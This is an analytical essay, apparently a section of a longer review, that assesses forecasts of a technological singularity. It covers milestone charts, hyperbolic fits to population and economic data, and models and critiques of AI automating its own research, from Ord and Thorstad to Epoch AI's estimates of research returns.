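The dates suggest a more serious problem. Three of the milestones lie between 100 and 1,000 years before 2000, three between 1,000 and 10,000 years, and three between 10,000 and 100,000. Each tenfold interval back to 10 billion years contains two to four. Real acceleration could produce this pattern, but so could people's tendency to remember recent events better than older ones. If important events happened at a steady rate, but people could name about as many from the past century as from the nine centuries before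 it, and about as many from those as from the previous nine thousand years, their list would give the same straight line.

On such a list of milestones, the rate of events is proportional to one over the time before the present. This is a hyperbola that goes to infinity on the day the list is written, whenever that is. A scholar who chose milestones the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

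Modis raises this possibility in an afterthought to his chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, but he doubted that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. Kurzweil answered the charge of arbitrary selection by saying that many different lists show the same trend. But nearly all of these lists date from the late 20th century, so their agreement can't rule out a bias that their authors shared.

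A better check is to count something that people recorded at the time. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, plotted the number of US patents and found rapid growth until about 1860, then ordinary exponential growth. Patent counts depend on the law and the cost of filing as well as on invention, so this is a rough test. Still, the doubling time has not kept shrinking in the way the milestone chart suggests it should.

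### Two curves through the same points

To make a forecast from the milestones, Modis defined the importance of each one as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next. He then assumed that all milestones are equally important, which makes the change each one introduces inversely proportional to the time until the next. Any bias in the choice of recent events therefore directly affects the measure of change.

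Modis fitted two curves. On the exponential one, each milestone brings about twice as much change as the one before, so each gap is about half as long and the gaps add up to a finite time. After 1995, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and an infinite amount of change less than a year later. This is well before Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he based largely on trends in computing. Modis thought the date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

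Modis preferred a bell-shaped curve, which describes the speed of growth along a logistic curve. On the bell-shaped curve, the rate of change peaked in the mid-1990s, and the next milestones are due in 2033, 2078 and 2146. Baby boomers would then see more change in their lives than anyone before or after them. The logistic version fitted slightly better, but Modis admitted that this was a weak argument. He also made an extrapolation as bold as any he criticised, using the curve's symmetry to conclude that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years.

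The exponential fit has clearly failed, since nobody can name five events between 2009 and 2021 that rank with the invention of writing. Modis had noticed by 2012 that the milestone due in 2009 had not happened. But his own curve may have failed too. If the AI systems that reached the public from late 2022 belong on the list, the next milestone came about ten years before he expected it. The gap of 27 years, compared with 45 between the two milestones before it, would suggest moderate acceleration, although anyone who lists AI today is judging a recent event and may be making the Facebook mistake.

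### Kurzweil's reply and the record of both men

Kurzweil replied to Modis in comments printed with Modis's chapter. He said he had never claimed that every exponential continues forever, and that his book makes the same point about S-curves as Modis does. He wrote that the law of accelerating returns is about the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, so most of Modis's counterexamples, such as economic output, car accidents and population, were irrelevant. He also rejected transistors per chip as a measure, because they belong to one method of computing. He said the right measure was calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, which had risen for more than a century through five successive technologies and was "speeding up, not slowing down".

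This is a good reply to much of the chapter. But if the law covers only information technology, the Cambrian explosion and the fall of Rome are not evidence for it, and the argument loses most of its long record. The reply does not mention the milestones.

Kurzweil also said that computing could improve by a further factor of trillions before it reached physical limits. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the doubling time of price-performance as shrinking from three years to one over the 20th century. A trillionfold improvement is 40 doublings, which would take 40 years at one doubling a year. In 2022, however, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about two and a half years, at which rate it would take a century. So price-performance has kept growing exponentially, as Kurzweil expected,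 but its growth has not kept speeding up.

The same book forecast that in 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations a second, the book's estimate for the brain. Adjusted for inflation, that price is about $6,000, which in 2019 could buy a machine with four of the best consumer graphics cards. That machine was 40 to 400 times slower than the forecast, depending on how precise the arithmetic has to be.

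Modis did no better, as the table shows.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Modis: transistors per chip will rise less than eightfold from about 3 billion | 80 billion by 2022 |
| Modis: internet use has reached its ceiling of 72% in the US and will stay near 67% in the EU | Above 90% in both by 2024 |
| Modis: US economic growth will slow steadily from 2013 | About 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8% in the 12 years before |
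| Modis: new versions of Windows will follow each other faster and faster after Windows XP | Windows 10 went longer without a successor than XP |
| Kurzweil: a $4,000 computer will match the brain's speed in 2019 | Too slow by a factor of 40 to 400 |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Open |

Modis's errors all come from fitting a ceiling too early, which he had himself named as a danger of the method.

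The forecast for 2029 looks much better than the one for 2019. In 2005 many AI researchers thought it absurdly early. By 2026 the best AI systems could solve research-level problems in mathematics and write large amounts of working software, and many forecasters considered 2029 an ordinary guess. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges cannot reliably tell it from a person in a typed conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took one system for the human 73 per cent of the time, but their chats lasted only five minutes, and the bet requires two-hour interviews.

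Even if Kurzweil wins, the law of accelerating returns will deserve only part of the credit. His forecast assumed far cheaper computing than anyone got, and AI companies made up the difference by spending much more. He also expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, which he called his primary thesis in his reply. Instead, engineers trained large neural networks on text and images, and these resemble the brain only loosely. His argument that better algorithms can matter more than faster chips was stronger. One planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This is one favourable example, but the general point has held up well in AI.

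In a comment printed beside Kurzweil's, Vinge wrote that the critical question was how much computing and what software are sufficient for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. Charts of past growth cannot show how much computing or what software would be sufficient.

### Blow-up dates from long series

Other researchers have looked for a date in measurable series such as population and economic output. Most fit a hyperbola, as von Foerster and colleagues did in 1960 when they used population data to arrive at late 2026.

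Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, studied world population and output over two thousand years and several stock indexes, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. All had grown faster than exponentially. Simple hyperbolic curves fitted to the data reach infinity in 2078 for population and in 2067 or 2068 for American shares. Because these dates were so uncertain, they added waves to the curve that shorten as the date approaches. This made the fit to population about four times closer and moved the date to 2056. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the population data, leaving out a few points at either end. The published estimate of 2052, plus or minus 10 years, comes from seven of these fits.

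The eighth analysis used only data up to 1970, and its result differed significantly from the others. This was in effect a small hindcast, and the method failed it, because someone applying it in 1970 would have predicted a different date. The added waves are another reason for caution. The Dow Jones version had nine adjustable parameters, and Johansen and Sornette rejected most of the fits because the parameter values fell outside the ranges they considered reasonable.

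They published a testable forecast that the Dow, then at about 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The first part was fairly close, as the Dow passed 36,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2024, but it ended 2025 at about 48,000. Extending its average 20th-century growth, a little over 5 per cent a year, would have given about 44,000. Simple exponential growth was therefore close to the actual result, while the accelerating curve was too high by a factor of about two.

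Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, in about 1970 on their figures. They argued that real singularities are always rounded off, and that the slowdown could mean humanity was entering the transition. That may be so, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because both continued acceleration and an end to it would count in the theory's favour.

A fitted hyperbola reaches infinity at a single date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that a growth law without randomness gives no measure of how uncertain that date is. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) dealt with this by including random shocks. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and half of the simulated futures had reached infinity by 2047. He took this as a sign that the economy is unstable in the long run, not as a literal forecast,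 and he noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

Bellina and colleagues show how widely the estimates can vary. They fitted hyperbolas to population, output, and two lists of milestones, one from Modis and one from the physicist Alexander Panov. The table lists their dates beside the others.

| Source | Data | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population to 1958 | 2026.9 ± 5.5 |
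| Johansen and Sornette | Population to 1998, simple curve | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population to 1999, with waves | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman | World output to 2019 | 2047 (median) |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis's milestones | 2058 ± 18 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's milestones | 2016 ± 3 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Bellina and colleagues | World output to 2018 | 2048 ± 0.4 |

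For population alone, the dates run from 2026 to 2084, although the stated margins of error are as small as seven months. These margins reflect how well a curve fits the data and exclude the much larger uncertainty about whether it is the right curve. The date for Panov's list had already passed when the paper appeared, which Bellina and colleagues take as a sign of how arbitrary such dates are.

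The blow-up date for Modis's milestones also contains a mistake. Modis counted his dates back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted the same figures back from 2020, which moves the internet to 2015. Correcting this makes the blow-up date earlier, at about 2038. Bellina and colleagues also ran a version of the model that advances one milestone at a time and never reaches infinity. It put the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, on either side of the supposed singularity. With the correction, the first of these moves to 2025, in the middle of the AI boom. This match is less impressive than it looks, because with so many lists, curves and margins of error, some dates are bound to fall near something important. An earlier fit to output per person gave a singularity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and Bellina and colleagues call that match essentially coincidental.

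Growth rates are a stricter test than dates. If a quantity is proportional to 1/(years left until the singularity)^p, its yearly growth rate must equal p divided by the years left. Bellina and colleagues' curve for world output has p = 2 and a singularity date of 2048, so it requires growth of about 7 per cent in 2018, when actual growth was about 3 per cent. Their population curve adds about 120 million people a year in the early 2020s, but the true figure was about 75 million. Both series were growing much too slowly to fit the model, although Bellina and colleagues describe them as in line with it.

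The same formula explains why so many of the dates fall within a few decades of each other. The time left before the singularity is p divided by the growth rate. Modern populations and economies grow by a few per cent a year, so the predicted date is usually between 25 and 70 years after the data end. If growth stayed at 4 per cent, a forecaster using p = 2 would predict a singularity 50 years ahead, and a decade later would still predict one 50 years ahead.

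In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen lists Vinge's date of 2005 to 2030, von Foerster's 2026, Kurzweil's 2045 and Johansen and Sornette's 2052, and puts his own estimate at around 2040. He concludes that innovation will become infinitely fast for all practical purposes within half a century. But the four dates he lists do not all refer to the same event. Vinge's is a guess about machine intelligence, von Foerster's extrapolates population growth, and Kurzweil's does not involve anything becoming infinite.

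Heylighen's own evidence shows how much apparent growth depends on what is measured. He calculates that a courier on horseback carried a letter at 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph sent 3, and modern cables carry billions, an increase of 100 billion times in 200 years. But he counts one letter per rider and the full capacity of the cable. A rider with a thousand letters carried 30 bits per second, ten times as much as the telegraph. The telegraph's advantage was that a message arrived in minutes, and the speed of light limits how much faster messages can arrive.

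### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like if computers were about to make its growth accelerate, and checked whether the economy looks like that now. He used this test instead of fitting a curve to growth.

In his model, whether growth speeds up depends on how easily computers can replace other things. If they replace workers easily, firms use more computing as it gets cheaper, and labour stops limiting production. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, which the economy can produce for itself, and growth speeds up. If computers replace workers poorly, the tasks that only people can do limit production, and cheaper computing adds less and less to output. The same reasoning applies to how willing consumers are to replace food and housing with digital goods.

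If an economic singularity were approaching, signs should appear well before growth takes off. For instance, productivity growth should be rising, along with capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock. Nordhaus devised seven such tests and applied them mainly to American data. Five failed, including the one for accelerating productivity. The two shares did rise, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century or more away. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

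These tests are more informative than a blow-up date because they can fail and each one checks a step in a mechanism. But Nordhaus's data predate the recent advances in AI, and the tests detect a technology only once firms have adopted it widely enough to affect national statistics. American output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973 and by about 1.5 per cent a year between 2005 and 2024. These figures are strong evidence that computers had not yet accelerated the economy, but weaker evidence about AI that can do most kinds of work, because no economy has had such AI.

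### Felt and measured change

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that technology has been accelerating at all. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in that time. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers and the contraceptive pill. He argues that people believe in acceleration because they have seen a chart of productivity that rises steeply after 1750. In his view, the rise reflects the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, which is not the same as technological progress.

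Nordmann's comparison has the same weakness as the milestones, since he chose the inventions himself. One reader shared his impression and so began a list of changes since about 1957, but found so many that he changed his mind.

Measurements support Nordmann better than his anecdotes do. American infant mortality fell from 100 deaths per 1,000 births in 1915 to 26 in 1960, and to about 5 in 2020. The percentage decline was fairly steady, at 3.0 per cent a year in the earlier period and 2.6 per cent in the later one, but the number of lives saved per 1,000 births fell from 74 to about 21. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon tried to separate technical progress from growth in labour and capital, and found that technical progress was about three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as it was afterwards.

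Some consumer technologies did spread faster than earlier ones. By Kurzweil's count, the telephone took 35 years to reach a quarter of Americans, television 26, the mobile phone 13 and the web 7. Computing also improved faster than almost any technology in Nordmann's grandmother's lifetime. So acceleration is real in information technology and in the spread of consumer products, but it is hard to find in health or in the productivity of the whole economy. This record does not fit Kurzweil's claim that acceleration is general, though it fits his narrower claim about information technology much better.

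Nordmann also gives an example of careless extrapolation, though later results support his criticism less clearly than he expected. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that this would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they ignored the great concentration needed to send each bit. The enthusiasts were wrong about 2020, but in 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a paralysed woman with electrodes in her brain had communicated at 62 words a minute by trying to speak. That is about 40 per cent of the speed of ordinary conversation, and she did not have to concentrate on one letter at a time.

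## The argument from AI that improves AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is based on a mechanism, machines that design better machines, and does not extrapolate from a historical trend. The failed forecasts of travel speed and population are therefore little evidence against it.

A simple model shows why past growth is poor evidence for or against a singularity. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) first assumes that people do the engineering. The growth rate of AI intelligence, A, is then proportional to human intelligence, I, which stays constant, so dA/dt = kIA and growth is exponential. When A reaches I, AI systems take over the engineering and A replaces I in the equation, so dA/dt = kA² and growth is hyperbolic. As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures A by processor speed, doubling every 18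 months, and puts the human brain 100 times ahead of the computers of 2020. Machines then catch up in ten years, and the formula reaches infinity about two years later. If the brain is 1,000 times ahead, the formula reaches infinity only five years later than that.

These dates depend on how the growth rate responds to the engineer's intelligence. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of that intelligence, A never becomes infinite. Before the handover, the engineer's intelligence doesn't change, so both versions of the model produce the same exponential curve. A forecaster couldn't tell which version was right, even with perfect data from that period.

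So the argument does extrapolate how much a better designer improves the next design. Chalmers assumed that skill at designing intelligent systems always rises in proportion to the designer's intelligence. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, a thousandfold gain takes about 73 generations, and the assumption has to hold through all of them. Chalmers supported the assumption by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance.

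The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example is far too little evidence, because it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without inventing anything similar. The first criticism is more damaging, because the argument needs returns to stay high over a long range, and one early example shows only that they are sometimes high, which nobody doubts.

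### The returns exponent

Economists have a standard way to describe returns to research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord applies it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power does, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). If β is above zero, each doubling of A divides a fixed team's growth rate by 2^β, so the team can't sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account of the economy,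 growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising.

AI changes where researchers come from. Suppose AI systems do all the research, using an amount of computing power C. The labour available is then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the basic growth law with a returns exponent of r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easy ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up.

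Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.32 times | 47 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.81 times | 4.7 years |

The formula reaches infinity only in the last row, after 5.3 years. But if the first doubling takes a month instead of a year, every time in the table is divided by 12, and even the top row reaches a thousandfold gain in under four years. How far AI gets in the next few years depends as much on how fast it is improving when people hand over the research to it as on r.

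The model also describes an increase in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That bound may be very low, though. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would arguably have little effect on the world.

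### How high the returns are

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote that post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They report estimates of λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when the returns exponent is above 1. Confusingly, they and several other researchers call this ratio r. They estimate the ratio by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of what it produces. If efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, the ratio is 2.

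They first measured effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, and highest for language models. The uncertainty was large, and the range of estimates included values below 1.

They then tried figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model training roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing gets about two thirds of the weight in research and people one third. With those numbers, λ/β is about 0.96, very close to the threshold.

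Both measures of effort are flawed. Papers on language don't include work that language researchers borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of linking the layers of a neural network that came from computer vision. Figures for one company leave out the university research it builds on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would raise the estimate. The data on results are no better, because they give only an average rate of improvement over several years, which the researchers have to assume was constant. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, computer chess is one of the few fields with frequent measurements of software progress.

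AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, which poses a harder problem for the argument. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies, but the supply of chips for their experiments hardly changes. If computing has two thirds of the weight, extra labour counts for only one third as much as the simple equation implies. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. With λ at 0.6, for instance, the OpenAI figures give a returns exponent of about 0.97 if AI labour can fully replace experiments and about 0.57 if it can replace them only partly. If it can't replace them at all, extra researchers add nothing in the long run, and no value of λ/β produces an explosion.

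Most of the disagreement is about this question of replacement, which can't be settled with historical data because computing and staff have grown together. Ho and Whitfill would like someone to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much they discover. They would also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips matters less. A frontier-scale test would cost as much as training a frontier model, so few organisations could run one. One reader of the post doubted that such experiments were the right approach and suggested studying what stops AI from doing an AI researcher's tasks, such as its need for so many examples.

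Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated probabilities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by running simulations with random values for three inputs: how much automation initially speeds up software progress (2 to 32 times), whether progress then accelerates (a 60 per cent chance), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). At least three years of AI progress occurred in one year in about 60 per cent of the runs, and at least ten years of progress in about 20 per cent.

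These percentages reflect the authors' judgement more than any measurement. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reasonably worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The simulation correctly calculates what the three guesses imply, but the 60 per cent chance of acceleration is an assumption. A reader who accepts Ho and Whitfill's correction for experiments would assume a much lower figure.

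### Why the length of each round matters

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an especially simple intelligence explosion, which Ord retells. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once AI systems do the work behind that progress, each doubling also makes them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years in total, by which time speed has doubled infinitely many times.

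Halving the time with every doubling corresponds to r = 2, with λ at 1 and β at 0, so Solomonoff in effect assumed no duplicated effort and no increase in difficulty. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time stays finite even if speed grows much more slowly. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the times in years are 2, 2/4, 2/9 and so on, which add up to about 3.3. If it is only n times as fast, the times are 2, 2/2, 2/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

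Ord uses examples like these to show what an infinite value requires when improvement comes in separate rounds, each lasting one generation time. His theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about completing infinitely many steps.
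- The gains add up to an infinite total.

The proof has three cases. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can take place before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite sum. If the gains have a finite total, A never passes that total however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds take place before a fixed date and carry A past every level.

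Very large gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, A becomes infinite after about a century. Whether A becomes infinite at a finite date therefore has little to do with the speed that people worry about.

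If the generation time is constant, no growth law reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, the law that gives a hyperbola in continuous time would add A² to A in each round. Starting from 1, the values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If a round takes a year, the doubling time falls from a year in the first round to about five weeks in the fifth. It never reaches zero, although a forecaster who watched only the doubling time would think it was heading for zero on a particular date.

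Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could make generation times arbitrarily short. The loops that improve AI run at very different speeds. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades to develop, while a better method of training a model takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But the fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. If the model itself stayed the same, it would probably run out of ways to improve its scaffold quite soon.

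In the table below, generations are assumed to have a minimum length. Each generation doubles capability. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 0.81 times as long as the one before (r = 1.3) until the minimum is reached.

| Shortest possible generation | Doublings before the floor matters | Gain by then | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 16 times | 36 months |
| 3 months | 7 | 128 times | 49 months |
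| 1 month | 12 | about 4,000 times | 59 months |
| 1 day | 29 | about 540 million times | 64 months |
| No floor | unlimited | infinite | 64 months |

If each generation takes at least one month, growth becomes an ordinary exponential after almost five years and never reaches infinity. By then capability has risen about 4,000-fold, and it keeps doubling every month until something else slows it down. Removing the infinity therefore makes the forecast only slightly less dramatic. A six-month minimum makes much more difference, so it would help a lot to know how short a generation can be.

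### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues against the strong hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and that human destiny will then depend on them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have given too little reason to expect the growth it requires, not that it is physically impossible.

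Thorstad first argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, so people should give it a low probability until they have excellent evidence. A reader commenting on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, replied that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so it is unremarkable to expect more of the same. But economic growth has fallen well below the hyperbola in recent decades, so the reader is predicting that an old pattern will resume. A better reply is that some important claims about AI are much less extraordinary than the one Thorstad chose. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, people would see a decade of progress every year.

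Thorstad's next argument is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Similarly, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Using AI to do the research doesn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the researchers.

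The figures for chips support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, so each one needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the last. If AI systems did this research, and each doubling of chip performance doubled the number of AI researchers, the workforce would grow by 100 per cent every time the difficulty grew by 14 per cent. That is a λ/β of about 5, well above the threshold. The commenter on *Summary* makes the general point that research output can grow faster than difficulty. The estimate somewhat overstates the strength of the feedback loop, since part of the past effort was spending on equipment, which AI labour can't replace. Even so, Thorstad needs evidence that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the supply of researchers, not just that it grows.

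Thorstad's history of Moore's law is a stronger objection to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculated the speed of AI improvement by dividing the design effort going into AI by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. To get hyperbolic growth, he assumed that effort was proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance inversely proportional to it, which amounts to r = 2, as in Solomonoff's case. In this model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom justified the fall in recalcitrance by supposing that capability had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is clearly right that effort was far from constant.

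Bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up its own development. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and leaves the other tenth alone, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast. Some parts of AI development look hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Thorstad writes that "just one bottleneck is enough to slow growth". That is true, but a tenfold speedup is still a large change, and if AI later learns to do nine tenths of the remaining work, the maximum rises to a hundredfold. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest where some step can't be automated at all. The most plausible bottleneck of this kind is a shortage of computing power for experiments.

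Thorstad also cites physical constraints, again using chips as his example. Transistors are now so small that heat and quantum effects interfere with them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. This is good evidence about one way of making chips. It is less relevant to the software loop, which already assumes a fixed supply of chips, and it doesn't show how much further software could improve.

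His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially but performance only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in 50 years, yet nobody would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

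Two of the five fields measure performance with Elo ratings, so Ord's point about that scale applies to them. A steady rise of 40 Elo points a year also multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by 1.26 every year, and neither description is more correct than the other. Thorstad's evidence still holds for the other three fields, which don't use a scale of this kind, but it concerns how well a machine does one task. The model of returns depends on how much research labour the machines supply, and twice the computing power can run twice as many AI researchers even if none of them is any cleverer.

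The commenter on *Summary* concedes that this would not make AI orders of magnitude smarter than people, but thinks that AI doing orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people would matter nearly as much. Thorstad's paper is a strong reply to anyone confident that superintelligence will arrive soon after human-level AI, but a weaker reply to someone who expects AI to speed up research greatly for a few years.

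### AI in AI research so far

The loop has already started in a small way. Ord lists AI systems that have found better methods for training neural networks, designed faster ways to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have said openly that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

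AI can help to improve AI without causing an explosion, as one well-documented case shows. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini and so cut the training time by 1 per cent. If every generation could shorten the next by 1 per cent forever, the Zeno condition would hold, and the generation times would add up to 100 times the first one. If the first took six months, the infinite value would arrive after 50 years. Nobody could repeat such a speedup indefinitely, and even if they could, hardly anyone would notice the acceleration for the first few decades.

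Figures for how much of the work AI does are easy to misread. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team works only about 1.7 times as fast. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the trial does not show how much AI helps now, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements to companies' impressions of their own productivity.

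Faster progress alone would not show that the loop sustains itself. AI companies have also been adding staff and chips, and either could speed up progress without any help from AI systems doing research. The useful comparison is between progress with and without those systems, given the same staff and computing power. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

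Even perfect records would not settle the long-run question. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third. In economists' models, this would count as hyperbolic growth. But Ord shows that if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It grows more than a thousandfold in a year, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. The returns measured over those months are some evidence about returns in the next few months, but much weaker evidence about returns after 20 more doublings.

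### Turning money into researchers

In *1960*, an essay he calls very speculative and largely credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Scott Alexander (2019) connects this argument to the long history of population growth. The time the world economy took to double fell for thousands of years, then stopped falling in about 1960. Alexander thinks this happened for the same reason that von Foerster's formula failed: once richer families had fewer children, wealth no longer produced researchers in the same way.

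The Industrial Revolution replaced some of the missing people with machines. In Alexander's example, a tractor does the work of many farmhands, but "tractors can't invent things". If AI can, a company could turn money into AI researchers by buying more computing power, and their discoveries would bring in more money. Hyperbolic growth could then resume even if the AI were not much cleverer than people. Alexander expects some other bottleneck to end it eventually.

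He overstates how regular the old pattern was. He writes that economists in ancient Egypt, Rome or medieval Burgundy would all have predicted an infinite economy for the early 21st century, give or take a century or two, but population estimates fit a hyperbola well only from about 1700. This doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that wealth fed back into ideas, as it also does in Kremer's model, and that falling birth rates weakened that feedback.

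*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a formal model with two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, the model reaches a singularity within six years when all software research and only 5 per cent of research in other fields is automated. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

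This result matters to anyone who thinks weak returns in software would rule out an explosion, because the loops can make up for each other. It doesn't establish the date of the singularity, which is an infinite value in a formula. The speed of automation is also assumed, and critics like Thorstad dispute that assumption.

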